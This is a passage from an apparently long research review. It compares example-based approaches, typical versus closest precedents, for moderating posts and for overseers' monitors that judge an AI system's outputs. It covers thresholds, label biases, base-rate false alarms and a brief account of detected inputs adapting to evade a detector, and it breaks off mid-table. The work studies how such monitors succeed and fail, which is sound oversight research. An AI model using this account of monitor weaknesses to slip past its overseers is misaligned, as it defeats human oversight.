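Typical examples also led Gemma 4 to judge some harmless posts unsafe. Among the posts Bluesky had labeled, it judged 27 safe under the written policy but unsafe with typical examples. The annotators agreed with the safe verdict on 22 of them, many of which contained mild insults or political argument.

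Examples take more compute because the model has to process many more posts, often with images. Gemma 4 was about 6.5 times slower with typical examples than with the policy, and about 16 times slower with similar ones. Software can process a fixed set of examples once and reuse the result, but similar examples differ for every post. Explicit examples also led Google's filters to block requests. The filters blocked 11.4% of the requests about labeled violations when the prompt contained examples, compared with at most 0.7% when it contained only the policy.

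### Close violations and distant safe posts

These results favor typical examples, but they don't test the prototype rule itself. The models were given real posts that lay near an average, and may well have used them as precedents. They weren't given the average itself and didn't measure distances from it. The Multi-Layer Prototype Moderator, by contrast, measures how far each prompt lies from the averages.

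The choice of safe examples may explain much of the gap between typical and similar examples. Suppose an ordinary user swears about a delayed train. Bluesky has labeled millions of posts, so a search will probably find ten "rude" ones with similar wording. But all the safe examples came from the accounts of 194 organizations, which seldom post such complaints, so the closest safe posts may be transport news. The model then gets violations that resemble the post and safe examples that don't. Typical examples create less of this contrast because they don't depend on the post under review.

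The violations also outnumbered the safe posts by nine to one. The eight open-weight models couldn't process so many examples at once, so the researchers asked each model three questions about every post: one about sexual content, one about gore and self-harm, and one about hostility. The hostility question came with 30 violations and 10 safe posts as examples.

The generalized context model, which adds up a new item's similarity to every remembered example, shows how the two imbalances could combine. Suppose similarity is exp(−distance) and all 40 examples are 2 units from a harmless post. The safe examples then have 25% of the total similarity because they make up 25% of the examples. If choosing similar examples brings the violations to a distance of 1 but the safe posts only to 1.5, the safe share falls to 17%. If both groups had moved to a distance of 1, it would have stayed at 25%.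 Language models don't necessarily weigh examples this way, but unequal numbers alone can't explain why similar examples did worse than typical ones, because the numbers were the same for both. The difference has to come from which posts the models saw.

An unsafe answer to any of the three questions flagged a post. If each question independently gave a false alarm 5% of the time, the three together would flag 14.3% of harmless posts. This procedure applied to all three kinds of example, so it doesn't explain their ranking, but it widens the gap between them. Under the same assumption, an increase from 4.8% to 10.7% per question would raise the overall rate from 13.6% to 28.7%. Gemini apparently answered only one question per post, which may have helped it. But GPT-5.6 apparently did too, and with typical examples it flagged 7.8% of random posts, compared with Gemini's 3.0%.

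Errors in Bluesky's labels may have added to the problem. The examples used those labels, and the annotators had rejected about one in six of the labels on the test posts. If a post is harmless, the "violations" closest to it probably include a disproportionate number of posts that Bluesky mislabeled. Posts near the average for a label are less likely to be mislabeled, so typical examples may have helped partly by leaving out these errors.

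### The same posts with different precedents

Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, changed several of these conditions. They used 3,689 of the ModerationBench posts, with written descriptions in place of the images. For each post, they retrieved the five closest other posts in the benchmark, whether safe or unsafe, and showed them with the human annotators' verdicts. The safe precedents could therefore come from ordinary users, and violations did not have to outnumber them.

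The tests used two models, Jev and Laya, which read ordinary text but return only a choice or a probability. Similar examples raised Jev's F1 from 73.2 to 79.1 out of 100 and its accuracy from 84.0% to 86.7%. They also raised its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random unsafe post above a random safe one, from 0.893 to 0.936.

Laya's results depended on how the researchers asked the question. When it chose between "safe" and "unsafe", similar examples raised its accuracy from 46.5% to 66.0%. When it gave a probability, they raised its AUROC from 0.658 to 0.723 but lowered its accuracy from 62.2% to 50.5%, so it got better at ranking the posts but worse at setting the cutoff between safe and unsafe. On two other collections of offensive posts, similar examples slightly improved Jev's ranking and made Laya's clearly worse.

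Mazzoni and Failla's result is good evidence that similar examples don't always cause the over-flagging that Majumdar and colleagues found. But it may overstate the benefit of similar examples, because the benchmark includes the organizations' posts. The closest match to a university's announcement is probably another organization's announcement, which is certain to be safe. Mazzoni and Failla also didn't test typical examples, so their study can't show which kind is better.

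Their other experiments suggest that adding precedents to written rules can improve accuracy. Jev had to decide which rule a post broke, if any, given the complete list of rules. Adding five similar cases raised its accuracy from 52.7% to 65.1% in six Reddit communities, and from 29.4% to 51.6% on Facebook's hate-speech policy. Laya got slightly worse in the first test and improved from 6.2% to 15.5% in the second.

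### Class-RAG

Meta had already built a system, *Class-RAG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2024), that gives safe and unsafe precedents equal space. It is designed to screen the prompts that people send to generative AI systems. "RAG" stands for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model reads stored documents before it answers.

The library began with CoPro, a collection of unsafe prompts and safe rewrites, grouped by concept. For each concept, the researchers used k-means to sort the safe and unsafe prompts separately into seven clusters each, and kept the example at the center of each cluster. This produced 3,484 safe and 3,566 unsafe examples. A large language model wrote a short explanation of nearly every label.

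When a new prompt arrives, Class-RAG retrieves the two nearest safe examples and the two nearest unsafe ones. Llama 3 8B, a smaller model that the researchers trained to use such examples, then classifies the prompt using all four and their explanations. Class-RAG thus combines the two approaches, using clustering to choose which cases enter the library and similarity to retrieve examples from it.

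Class-RAG and the same model without retrieval both had perfect scores on new CoPro prompts, but Class-RAG did better on prompts from other sources. The scores are areas under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes precision across all thresholds. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the share of unsafe prompts. On a collection called I2P++, Class-RAG scored only 0.229 with its original library. Adding 1,691 examples to the library raised the score to 0.791 without retraining.

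The new examples came from I2P++ and one other collection, but none were prompts used in the test. The increase therefore shows how quickly the system can adapt once somebody has labeled examples of a new kind, though not that it can handle new kinds of prompt without such examples.

The researchers also disguised the prompts in eight ways, for example with typing errors and extra spaces. Averaged over the plain and disguised versions, the score rose from 0.235 to 0.677. One table lists 0.912 instead of 0.677, which is inconsistent with the table's own rows.

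The average score on I2P++ was 0.303 with no examples and 0.235 with four examples from the original library, so precedents too far from the prompt seem to have lowered the score. With the enlarged library, the score rose to 0.632 with two examples, 0.677 with four and 0.721 with eight.

In another experiment, Chen and colleagues reversed every label in the library and removed the explanations. A model that followed its precedents completely would have reversed all its verdicts. For safe prompts, 99.49% of the verdicts became "unsafe", but for unsafe prompts only 12.29% became "safe". The researchers attribute the difference to Llama 3's safety training, which had taught the model to recognize some harmful content regardless of how the examples were labeled.

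This asymmetry may limit the damage from an overseer's mistaken approval, because the model can still recognize a harmful output that resembles the approved one. But a mistaken rejection could cause false alarms on everything similar, and if an organization decides to permit something it used to prohibit, new approvals may have little effect. The experiment reversed all the labels at once, however, so it doesn't show how much a single wrong label would matter.

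### Precedents that the model writes itself

Retrieval can fail because the library contains no case that isolates the relevant feature. *CARO* (Wu, Lu and Mou, 2026) gives an example in which someone asks why a complaint about a roommate has to mention that the roommate is from Inner Mongolia. The remark is harmless, and the person making it is even objecting to stereotyping. But the retrieved examples included hostile comments about people from another region, and the researchers suggest that such examples can lead a model to flag the remark.

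CARO uses retrieval only during training. For each training text, software finds similar labeled cases, and a large model, DeepSeek R1, writes out reasoning that compares the text with them. If the reasoning leads to the wrong label, the model tries again. The researchers then train a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the results. A final round of training makes it more likely to reason from analogies. Once trained, the smaller model has no library of cases and writes its own for comparison. For the remark about the roommate, it wrote equally harmless questions such as "Why don't you say it's from Guizhou?"

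Wu and colleagues tested CARO on Chinese posts in six categories, including political content, bias and harmless text. The table shows F1 on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Method | All categories | Harmless posts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B without extra training | 64.3 | 48.8 |
| Class-RAG | 75.5 | 56.0 |
| Training on the labels alone | 84.2 | 63.7 |
| Training on ordinary step-by-step reasoning | 80.0 | 65.4 |
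| CARO | 89.2 | 74.6 |

Class-RAG did worse than ordinary training on the labels, so retrieving similar cases was not enough on this task. CARO's lead over ordinary step-by-step reasoning suggests that the analogies themselves helped. Most of CARO's improvement came from the first round of training, which raised the score from 64.3 to 85.5. The final round added only 0.4 points, although it increased the share of answers with an explicit analogy from 93.5% to 99.3%.

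CARO loses one of the main advantages of precedents because a reviewer can't trace its verdicts to stored cases. It writes its own cases, which nobody has approved, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of its analogies may be misleading. An invented precedent can improve a model's reasoning, but it isn't evidence that the organization has treated a similar case the same way.

### Letting the precedents vote

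Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CaseLaw*, took the opposite approach and removed the language model from the final decision. Their system, developed at the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu, retrieves the 16 closest past cases. Each case votes for its own label if the new post is similar enough to meet that case's threshold, and the label with the most votes wins. If no case is close enough, the post goes to a human reviewer. This is close to a pure nearest-precedent rule, although it relies on several precedents and includes rejected ones.

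The researchers tested CaseLaw on posts about conflict between men and women, which moderators had sorted into four levels of risk. Its mean recall across the levels was 83.9%, compared with 78.6% for Class-RAG. They then introduced exemptions, such as one for posts that only give legal information, which changed the labels of 20% of the posts. CaseLaw's mean recall fell to 82.8% after moderators relabeled the affected cases, while Class-RAG's fell to 66.1%.

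Class-RAG could also use an updated library, so the lack of one doesn't explain its decline. The exemptions gave some posts a lower risk level than the old policy had, so Class-RAG had to become more lenient. The label-flipping test had already shown that it was hard to shift in that direction. CaseLaw has no classifier that could have retained the old policy.

Voting works only if the embedding captures what matters for the moderation decision. In a separate test with equal numbers of safe and unsafe posts, CaseLaw correctly accepted 68.8% of the safe ones when it compared the raw text and 88.0% when it compared structured summaries. The summaries quote the riskiest phrases and state the post's main claim, topic and type of expression. A model trained on 100,000 annotated posts writes these summaries, so the system needs far more preparation than its "training-free" description suggests.

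Explanations can also help. *Customize Multi-modal RAI Guardrails with Precedent-based predictions* (2025) describes a moderator that reads precedents together with the reasons for their verdicts. Performance fell by about 2% when the researchers removed either the reasons or the policy definition.

### Equal numbers from each side

Class-RAG retrieves as many safe examples as unsafe ones, while Majumdar and colleagues' models received nine times as many violations as safe posts. Lu and colleagues measured how much this balance matters in a system that uses voting. They kept the library the same size and changed only the ratio of the most common label to the rarest.

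| Cases with the most common label, per case with the rarest | Recall for the worst-served label | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (balanced) | 76.6% | 83.8 |
| 2 | 71.9% | 81.8 |
| 4 | 63.7% | 76.5 |
| 8 | 51.4% | 69.3 |

Common labels won votes because the library held more examples of them, even when they fitted the post less well. Near-duplicates had a similar effect, because many copies of one decision can outvote several distinct cases. If that decision was wrong, every copy repeats the error. When 75% of the library consisted of cases with a near-duplicate, the mean F1 fell to 69.5.

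Balanced retrieval also makes it easier to compare distances. If a model always sees two safe and two unsafe examples, their number doesn't favor either verdict, so the verdict has to depend on which examples fit better. CoPro suits this method especially well because its safe prompts are rewrites of the unsafe ones, so the nearest safe example is often about as close as the nearest unsafe one. Majumdar and colleagues' safe examples were not rewrites of the violations.

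Balance probably accounts for only part of the difference between the studies. Meta trained its model to use retrieved examples and gave it explanations, while the models in the Bluesky test had neither. The studies also used different measures. The area under the precision-recall curve depends only on how a system ranks the prompts, so raising every prompt's risk score by the same amount would leave it unchanged but would increase the false-alarm rate. Laya's ranking improved while its accuracy fell, so similar examples could have helped Class-RAG's ranking even if they also made it more likely to flag harmless prompts.

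A library with equal numbers of safe and unsafe posts is not always the right mixture either. More than 97% of random Bluesky posts are safe, so an equal mixture would make violations look far more common than they are. Mazzoni and Failla's precedents came from the same collection as the posts under review, which may be one reason the precedents helped Jev.

One remedy for Bluesky would be to add ordinary users' harmless posts to the library. Unlabeled posts are plentiful and nearly all are safe, but the most useful ones would be those that look like violations. The annotators judged 34.6% of these lookalikes unsafe, so someone would have to check them before a system could use them as safe precedents.

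## How language-model judges use the examples they are shown

A language model that judges from examples receives them as text along with the new output, without a formula for distance or a threshold. Its earlier training determines how much the examples influence its verdict. Researchers call this use of examples in-context learning. In few-shot judging, the prompt includes a few labeled examples, while zero-shot judging relies on instructions alone.

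### Similarity or a simple rule

*Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights* (Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) describes a test that distinguishes generalizing by rule from generalizing by similarity. Each item had two features. The model saw AX and AW with one label and BW with another, then had to label BX. The first feature alone explains all the labels, so a model that follows the simplest rule gives BX the label of BW. For a model that compares whole items, both labels fit equally well, because BX shares one feature with AX and one with BW.

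Small transformers (the kind of network behind most language models) trained on artificial data followed the rule every time for items they had learned during training, but went entirely by similarity when the items appeared only in the prompt. A language model with 70 billion parameters, tested on words for shapes and colors, fell in between, relying on the informative feature more than pure similarity would predict. This tendency was weaker in a model with 7 billion parameters and almost absent in one with 1 billion.

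However, the test can't distinguish a rule from a comparison with averages. If A and X count as 1, and B and W as 0, the average of AX and AW is (1, 0.5). BX, at (0, 1), is 1.12 from that average and 1 from BW. The nearest-mean classifier would choose the same label as the simple rule, while the nearest-neighbor classifier would have a tie, because AX and BW are equally close to BX.

### Labels, order and copying

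Early work on GPT-3 found that features of the prompt unrelated to the new item could determine the answer. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, gave a small version of the model four labeled film reviews and asked it whether other reviews were positive or negative. Changing the order of the examples could raise accuracy from 54.3%, close to chance, to 93.4%.

The model favored the most common label among the examples, and also labels near the end of the prompt. The second bias could outweigh the first. After three positive examples and then a negative one, nearly 90% of the answers were negative.

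To correct the bias introduced by the examples, Zhao and colleagues measured the model's response to an input with no content. With one pair of examples, the model rated the text "N/A" as 61.8% likely to be positive, where an unbiased model would give 50%. They then divided each probability by the matching one for "N/A". A review rated 60% positive would score 0.60 / 0.618 = 0.97 for positive and 0.40 / 0.382 = 1.05 for negative, so the verdict would become negative. With two labels, this is the same as raising the threshold for a positive verdict from 50% to 61.8%. The correction improved average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points, which suggests that the examples had often shifted the model's threshold without harming its ability to tell good reviews from bad ones.

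A label has the most influence when its example is very close to the new item. In *Z-ICL*, Lyu, Min and colleagues (2022) found that with randomly chosen examples, the model GPT-J scored almost as well with random labels (67.4) as with correct ones (67.9). With the closest examples, random labels made it significantly worse. When the examples included a copy of the product review that GPT-J had to classify, it repeated the copy's label 90.8% of the time if the label was correct and 73.9% of the time if it was wrong. A single false label therefore cut its accuracy on these reviews from 73.2% without any examples to about 26%.

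Models do more than copy the examples they are shown, although this copying looks like the nearest-precedent rule. In *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) tested GPT-3 on one collection of film reviews using examples from another.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 with random examples | 88.0% |
| Vote of the closest examples, general encoder | 50.2% |
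| GPT-3 with the same closest examples | 92.0% |
| Vote of the closest examples, encoder trained on film reviews | 92.5% |
| GPT-3 with examples chosen by that encoder | 93.4% |

With the general encoder, the labels of the closest examples predicted the correct label no better than guessing, but GPT-3 still did better when shown those examples than when shown random ones. The benefit probably came from the examples' content or style. With an encoder trained to recognize the relevant quality, a simple vote among the closest examples' labels did almost as well as GPT-3.

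Liu and colleagues also tested GPT-3 on 100 factual questions. It answered 46% correctly after seeing the ten closest examples and 31% after seeing the ten farthest.

### Judges of AI outputs

More recent models often judge well without examples, so examples can add less. In *UDHRBench*, Raad, Morssy and colleagues (2026) collected chatbots' answers to questions about human rights. Experts marked each answer as consistent or inconsistent with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Four models judged the answers once from instructions alone and once with four fixed examples, two consistent and two inconsistent. The table shows their error rates, calculated from the published counts.

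| Judge | False alarms, no examples | False alarms, four examples | Misses, no examples | Misses, four examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 11.2% | 9.5% | 10.2% | 11.7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 6.8% | 6.0% | 20.9% | 23.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 6.4% | 18.0% | 18.8% |
| Fanar | 0.9% | 2.7% | 74.3% | 54.8% |

The first three judges became more lenient, with fewer false alarms but more misses. Fanar, a Qatari model that had missed most of the violations, became stricter. Raad and colleagues conclude that the examples mainly changed how readily the judges flagged violations. Gemini did improve somewhat, since it made 50 fewer false alarms and eight more misses.

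The researchers also had the models judge 711 answers that the experts considered only partly consistent with the Declaration. The examples made the most extreme judges more moderate, but the order from strictest to most lenient stayed the same. *Perspective Transition of Large Language Models for Solving Subjective Tasks* (2025) similarly reports that examples do not always help on subjective tasks.

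The mix of labels can still distort a judge's verdicts. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) showed Llama 3.1 8B four examples, then asked it to accept or reject a model's answers to questions about videos by comparing each with a reference answer. They kept the same 200 answers per dataset and changed only the examples.

| Examples shown | Accepted, first dataset | Accepted, second dataset |
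|---|---|---|
| One accepted, three rejected | 58.0% | 64.0% |
| Two of each (two sets) | 55.5% and 55.0% | 61.5% and 66.0% |
| Three accepted, one rejected | 86.0% | 83.0% |
| Human verdicts | 56.5% | 63.5% |

Showing the judge mostly accepted examples made it far too lenient, while showing it mostly rejected ones had little effect. On the first dataset, the lenient judge wrongly accepted 66 answers and wrongly rejected only seven. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the model already tended to accept answers, so the accepted examples reinforced that tendency and the rejected ones had to overcome it.

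This is a serious problem for an overseer who has only approved outputs to use as examples, because a prompt containing only approvals would be even more one-sided than the worst set in this experiment. The evidence is limited, though. Only one set contained mostly acceptances, and it also had a different mix of question types. The judge was a small model from 2024 whose agreement with people was only fair even when its examples were balanced. The researchers also did not test a stronger skew toward rejection, such as the nine-to-one imbalance in ModerationBench.

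Ahmad and colleagues also tried prompts with a single example. Across five draws, the acceptance rate on the first dataset ranged from 53.1% to 71.2%. Some of that spread may reflect differences in the answers, because the model that wrote them saw the same examples. Ahmad and colleagues recommend balancing the labels and averaging results over at least four draws.

### How many examples, and in what order

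More examples can dilute the influence of an odd one, but they can also lower accuracy. *The Few-shot Dilemma* (Tang, Tuncel and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on classifying software requirements, with up to 160 examples in the prompt. On the larger of two datasets, GPT-4o and three other models did best with about 5 to 20 examples, then gradually got worse as more were added. DeepSeek-V3 leveled off, Mistral 7B kept improving, and the smallest model got worse from the start. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025) reports a similar rise and fall for GPT-4o in detecting deception.

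*MIR-Bench* (2025) investigated why adding more examples eventually stops improving a model's performance. The model might be unable to find the most useful examples in a long prompt, or it might be unable to combine so much information. The researchers compared prompts full of different examples with prompts that repeated the same 16, and concluded that the difficulty lay in combining information. Chen and Zhang's advice against relying on very few precedents therefore doesn't mean that an overseer should include as many as possible.

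No one seems to have published a measurement of order effects in the leading models of 2026 comparable to that of Zhao and colleagues. Recent studies of judges tend to control the order of examples without measuring its effect. Ahmad and colleagues kept the order fixed within each set, and Raad and colleagues alternated acceptable and unacceptable examples. An overseer can easily check for order effects by running the same prompt with the examples in several orders and counting how many verdicts change.

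### Retrieved examples or a fixed set

ModerationBench compared the effects of showing a judge typical examples and the closest examples, but the judge was assessing social media posts. No published experiment appears to have made that comparison for a judge of AI outputs. Studies of other tasks compare the closest examples with random, varied or carefully chosen fixed ones, and their results conflict.

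In *CEA-LIST at CheckThat! 2025* (2025), models had to decide whether sentences were subjective. GPT-4o-mini averaged an F1 of 0.76 with random examples, 0.75 with the least similar ones and 0.70 with the most similar. *Sample Efficient Demonstration Selection for In-Context Learning* (2025) also found that one well-chosen set of examples, used for every question, outperformed retrieving the nearest ones.

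Other results favor similar examples, at least for some purposes. Tang and colleagues found that almost every model did best with examples that shared distinctive keywords with the new item. Similar examples also gave the highest precision in *TraceLLM* (2026), which traced links between software requirements, but varied examples did better on a score that gave more weight to recall. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) cites a comparison of seven ways to select examples for judging whether documents answer a search query. The comparison favored using many examples from the same query.

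Some of the disagreement may come from the examples' labels. *Large Language Models for Biomedical Article Classification* (2026) points out that in an unbalanced collection, all the closest examples may have the same label, and the model may simply repeat it. Retrieving the closest examples can therefore change the mix of labels from one prompt to the next, while a fixed set keeps it constant. A fair comparison of typical and closest examples would need the same number of each label, in the same order, in both conditions.

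### AI law clerks

Courts have to connect new facts to both earlier cases and a structured body of law. Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kruse (2026), in *Can Doctrine Harness Silicon Law Clerks?*, tested which kind of material helps language models do the same. The experiment, at the Max Planck Institute for Research on Collective Goods and the University of Zurich, used 13 decisions by the European Court of Human Rights on freedom of assembly. Each model read a short summary of the facts, predicted whether the Court had found a violation and explained its prediction. The six treatments differed in what else the model received:

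- **Facts only:** no further material.
- **Outline:** the stages of the Court's legal test, such as whether the state interfered with the right and whether the interference was justified.
- **Similar passages:** up to 20 excerpts from the Court's guide to its case law, chosen for their resemblance to the facts.
- **Structured doctrine:** material found by following a map from each stage of the test to the relevant legal questions and rulings.
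- **Both, separate:** similar passages and structured doctrine in separate sections.
- **Both, combined:** a plan written by GPT-5 from the two sources, listing the decisive questions and the precedents for each, but no conclusions.

The seven model settings included GPT-5 at low and high reasoning effort. The table shows the share of correct predictions for all seven together and for four of them.

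| Material | All seven | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-4o | GPT-5, high effort | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts only | 72.9% | 64.1% | 76.9% | 84.7% | 38.5% |
| Outline | 74.9% | 77.0% | 76.9% | 92.4% | 39.3% |
| Similar passages | 80.2% | 100% | 100% | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| Structured doctrine | 87.2% | 87.2% | 92.3% | 84.6% | 69.2% |
| Both, separate | 90.1% | 100% | 100% | 76.9% | 69.2% |
| Both, combined | 95.6% | 84.7% | 100% | 100% | 84.6% |

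Structured doctrine helped more on average than similar passages, and more reliably. With doctrine, every model was at least about as accurate as with the facts alone, but similar passages reduced GPT-5's accuracy at both levels of effort. At high effort, the drop was equivalent to going from 11 correct cases to seven.

The ranking is less clear for DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o, the only two models whose training ended before the Court decided the cases. For these two, similar passages worked better than structured doctrine. The other models may have drawn on some of the rulings from their training data. But the guide was a 2025 edition, and if it discusses any of the 13 rulings, the passages could have revealed the answer even to DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o. The combined plans may also have included information about the rulings from GPT-5's training data, because GPT-5 wrote the plans for every model.

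Engel and colleagues also measured the quality of the explanations, mostly using language models as graders. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average rose from 0.64 with facts only to 0.68 with similar passages, 0.71 with structured doctrine and 0.78 with the combined plan. Their composite score shows larger gains from retrieval, but it seems to contain an error. Under the paper's formula, the composite score should equal the answer score for treatments without retrieval, but the published composites are a quarter lower.

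The experiment compares two ways of finding legal material, by resemblance to the facts or by the legal question at issue. It doesn't directly compare precedents with principles, because the similar passages were summaries of the Court's case law, not past judgments, and the structured doctrine included individual rulings. With only 13 cases on one right, the exact percentages mean little, but GPT-5's result suggests that material resembling a case can mislead even a strong model.

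### When the closest example points the wrong way

Suppose a travel company uses a language model to judge its assistant's replies. The model's prompt contains three past replies and a new one, along with the facts on record.

| Item | Reply | Facts on record | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | "I can't confirm the visa rules. Please ask the embassy." | The assistant had no visa information | approved |
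| Example 2 | "We'll refund your missed flight within a week." | The fare was nonrefundable | rejected |
| Example 3 | "I've canceled your room for June 14. You won't be charged." | Free cancellation until June 12; customer asked on June 10 | approved |
| New reply | "I've canceled your room for June 21. You won't be charged." | Free cancellation until June 19; customer asked on June 20 | ? |

The new reply differs from Example 3 only in the date, but the customer missed the deadline and will have to pay, so the judge should reject the reply. All the biases found in earlier models favor approval, because most of the examples are approved, including the last one and the closest one. A strong model may notice the deadline anyway, but nothing in the prompt identifies it as the important fact.

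If Example 3 included the reason "Approved because the customer asked before the deadline, so the promise of no charge was true", the judge would have a condition to check. June 20 is after June 19, so the condition fails, and the same precedent supports rejection. A court would distinguish the earlier case in the same way. A vaguer reason, such as "Approved because the reply clearly confirms the cancellation", would make the wrong verdict more likely.

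*How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) suggests that a precedent's label and its facts can have opposite effects on a decision. The experiment used refund, warranty and claim requests that were close calls under written policies. All three models tested were more likely to reach a decision when similar precedents were labeled with it. In the two models tested for both effects, the precedents' facts had the opposite effect. This may be due to contrast, since a late cancellation may look worse beside one made in time.

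With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the precedents' labels had an effect of tens of percentage points when the precedents were close variants of the request, and a much smaller effect when they were variants of a different request under the same policy. The facts had an effect in both cases.

The evidence is less direct on whether examples help a judge more when they come with reasons. In Hassell and colleagues' work, cases with critiques helped more than cases with only the correct answer, but the critiques also included general lessons, and the tasks did not involve judging AI outputs. There seems to be no test in which the only change is adding a reason to a judge's example.

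Developers have begun to use the reasons for verdicts when they train or tune judges. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) observes that the usual training method rewards only the correct verdict, even when the data include a written reason that identifies the decisive criterion. In the method from *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026), when the judge and a human both reject an explanation, another model checks whether they did so for the same reasons.

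That check is useful because a correct verdict can rest on the wrong features. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, extracted the passages that drove a legal classifier's predictions of human rights violations. These differed substantially from the passages legal experts considered reasons for a violation. An overseer can test for the same problem in the travel example by changing only the date of the customer's request, from June 20 to June 18. If the judge is using the stated reason, its verdict should change.

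## False alarms on new but acceptable outputs

Both rules flag an output that is too unlike the approved ones. That can happen because the AI system misbehaved, but also because a customer wrote in Swahili, the company launched a new product or the system found a better way to do the job. Distance doesn't distinguish these cases, which is why both rules flagged output D in the nine-point example.

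The two rules also raise false alarms on different outputs. Suppose 95% of a company's approved emails are about refunds and 5% are about password resets. The average lies among the refund emails, so the prototype rule may flag every password reset, even though reviewers have approved dozens of them. It flagged output B for a similar reason. The nearest-precedent rule accepts a reset that resembles a stored one, but it flags anything too far from every precedent. Precedents are farthest apart where approvals are few or varied, so this rule will probably flag good poems more often than good refund emails.

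Researchers call the search for unfamiliar items out-of-distribution detection. *AP-OOD* (2026) gives the example of a news summarizer that receives a cooking recipe. Nothing is wrong with the recipe, but the summarizer may handle it badly without indicating any uncertainty. A flag from this kind of detector means that past experience may not apply to an item, but the item may still be acceptable.

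### Setting the threshold

An overseer who sets the threshold from approved outputs alone has to keep some of them out of the stored set and use those to set it. Each stored output is its own closest precedent, so a threshold based on stored outputs would be far too tight.

Suppose the overseer stores 1,000 approved outputs and holds back another 199. It measures each held-back output's distance from the stored average, or from its closest stored precedent, ranks the distances from smallest to largest, and sets the threshold at the 190th. If the next acceptable output comes from the same source, its distance is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined ranking. The last ten places are beyond the threshold, so the false-alarm rate is 10/200, or 5%. A rate of 1% requires at least 99 held-back outputs, and 0.1% requires at least 999.

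Developers sometimes choose very loose thresholds. The activity-log system in *Continuous Behavioral Authentication via Multi-Expert BERT Log Analysis for Secure Data Sharing* accepts anything within the distance that covers 99.9% of its normal records. It leaves out the farthest 0.1% because those records are noisy and would push the boundary outward.

This procedure works for either rule, so both can have the same false-alarm rate on familiar outputs. They will still differ in which outputs they flag and how many unacceptable ones they miss. The rate is also an average over every kind of output. In the email example, a prototype rule that flags all the password resets and none of the refunds has a false-alarm rate of 5%.

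The calculation assumes that new outputs resemble the held-back ones. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016) discuss this limit for conformal prediction, a family of methods based on the same reasoning. They imagine an army that learns its enemy has a tank detector and starts disguising its tanks, so that using the detector changes the inputs it receives. A new product or group of customers can also break the assumption, without anyone intending it.

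If a fraction q of acceptable outputs is of a new kind, the overall false-alarm rate is:

(1 − q) × α + q × β

where α is the rate on familiar outputs and β the rate on new ones. The threshold fixes α, but the held-back approvals contain no information about β.

### When most flags are wrong

Suppose an AI system produces 10,000 outputs, of which 10 are unacceptable and 500 are acceptable but of a new kind. The numbers are invented, but the flagging rates are not extreme.

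| Outputs | Number | Share flagged | Flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | 10 | 90% | 9 |
| Acceptable, new kind | 500 | 60% | 300 |
| Acceptable, familiar | 9,490 | 1% | 95 |

Of the overseer's 404 flags, only 9, or 2%, are right, and about 395 are false alarms. The new kind makes up 5% of the outputs but causes three-quarters of the false alarms. But the overall false-alarm rate is 4%, compared with the 13.6% that typical examples produced on ModerationBench's random posts.

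Novelty causes only part of the problem. Even if the overseer wrongly flagged acceptable outputs of the new kind at the same 1% rate as familiar ones, about 8% of its flags would be right. For half of them to be right, it could raise only nine false alarms among 9,990 acceptable outputs, a rate below 0.1%.

Computer security researchers faced this problem decades ago with intrusion detection systems, some of which treat any unusual network activity as a possible break-in. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, considered a small installation with about 100,000 events a day, two of them intrusions. For two-thirds of its alarms to be real, a detector that catches every intrusion can raise false alarms on no more than about one in 100,000 harmless events. If it raises them on one in 1,000, there are about 100 false alarms a day and only 2% of alarms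 are real. Catching more intrusions hardly helps, because harmless events far outnumber them.

People also stop responding to alarms that are usually false. Axelsson found no experiments on this in computer security, but studies of power stations and factories suggested that most operators would stop trusting a device if half its alarms were false. In the invented case, a reviewer who approved every flagged output without reading it would be right 98% of the time.

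Sommer and Paxson (2010) observed that despite extensive research, organizations rarely used machine learning to detect intrusions. They argued that finding attacks differs fundamentally from the tasks at which machine learning succeeds. In a short version of the argument, which the slides *Considerations and Pitfalls* credit to Sommer, much of machine learning concentrates on common cases, where errors do little harm, while intrusion detection looks for outliers, where an error leaves a system vulnerable or wastes an analyst's time. Sommer and Paxson also list a "semantic gap" among the difficulties, meaning that an operator can't tell from an unusual reading what is going on.

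The comparison may be too pessimistic for AI systems that fail often. *MAADBench* (2026) measured anomalies in teams of language-model agents working on mathematics and code. The anomaly rate was below 3% when agents verified results and about 27% to 39% when they used tools. If a detector catches 90% of anomalies and flags 5% of normal actions, 36% of its flags are correct when 3% of actions are anomalous, and 89% are correct when 30% are. An overseer can therefore use a stricter threshold for tool use than for verification.

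### The two rules on the same data

Researchers have compared the rules most directly on images. In *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, Kimin Lee and colleagues (2018) scored each image by its Mahalanobis distance from the closest class average, a version of the prototype rule that uses each class average as a prototype.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) compared that method with nearest neighbors. Both methods used the same network, trained on 50,000 small images in ten classes, and thresholds that let 95% of familiar images through. The table shows the share of unfamiliar images that also got through. These are misses, although the paper calls them false positives.

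| Source of unfamiliar images | Mahalanobis distance | Nearest neighbors |
|---|---|---|
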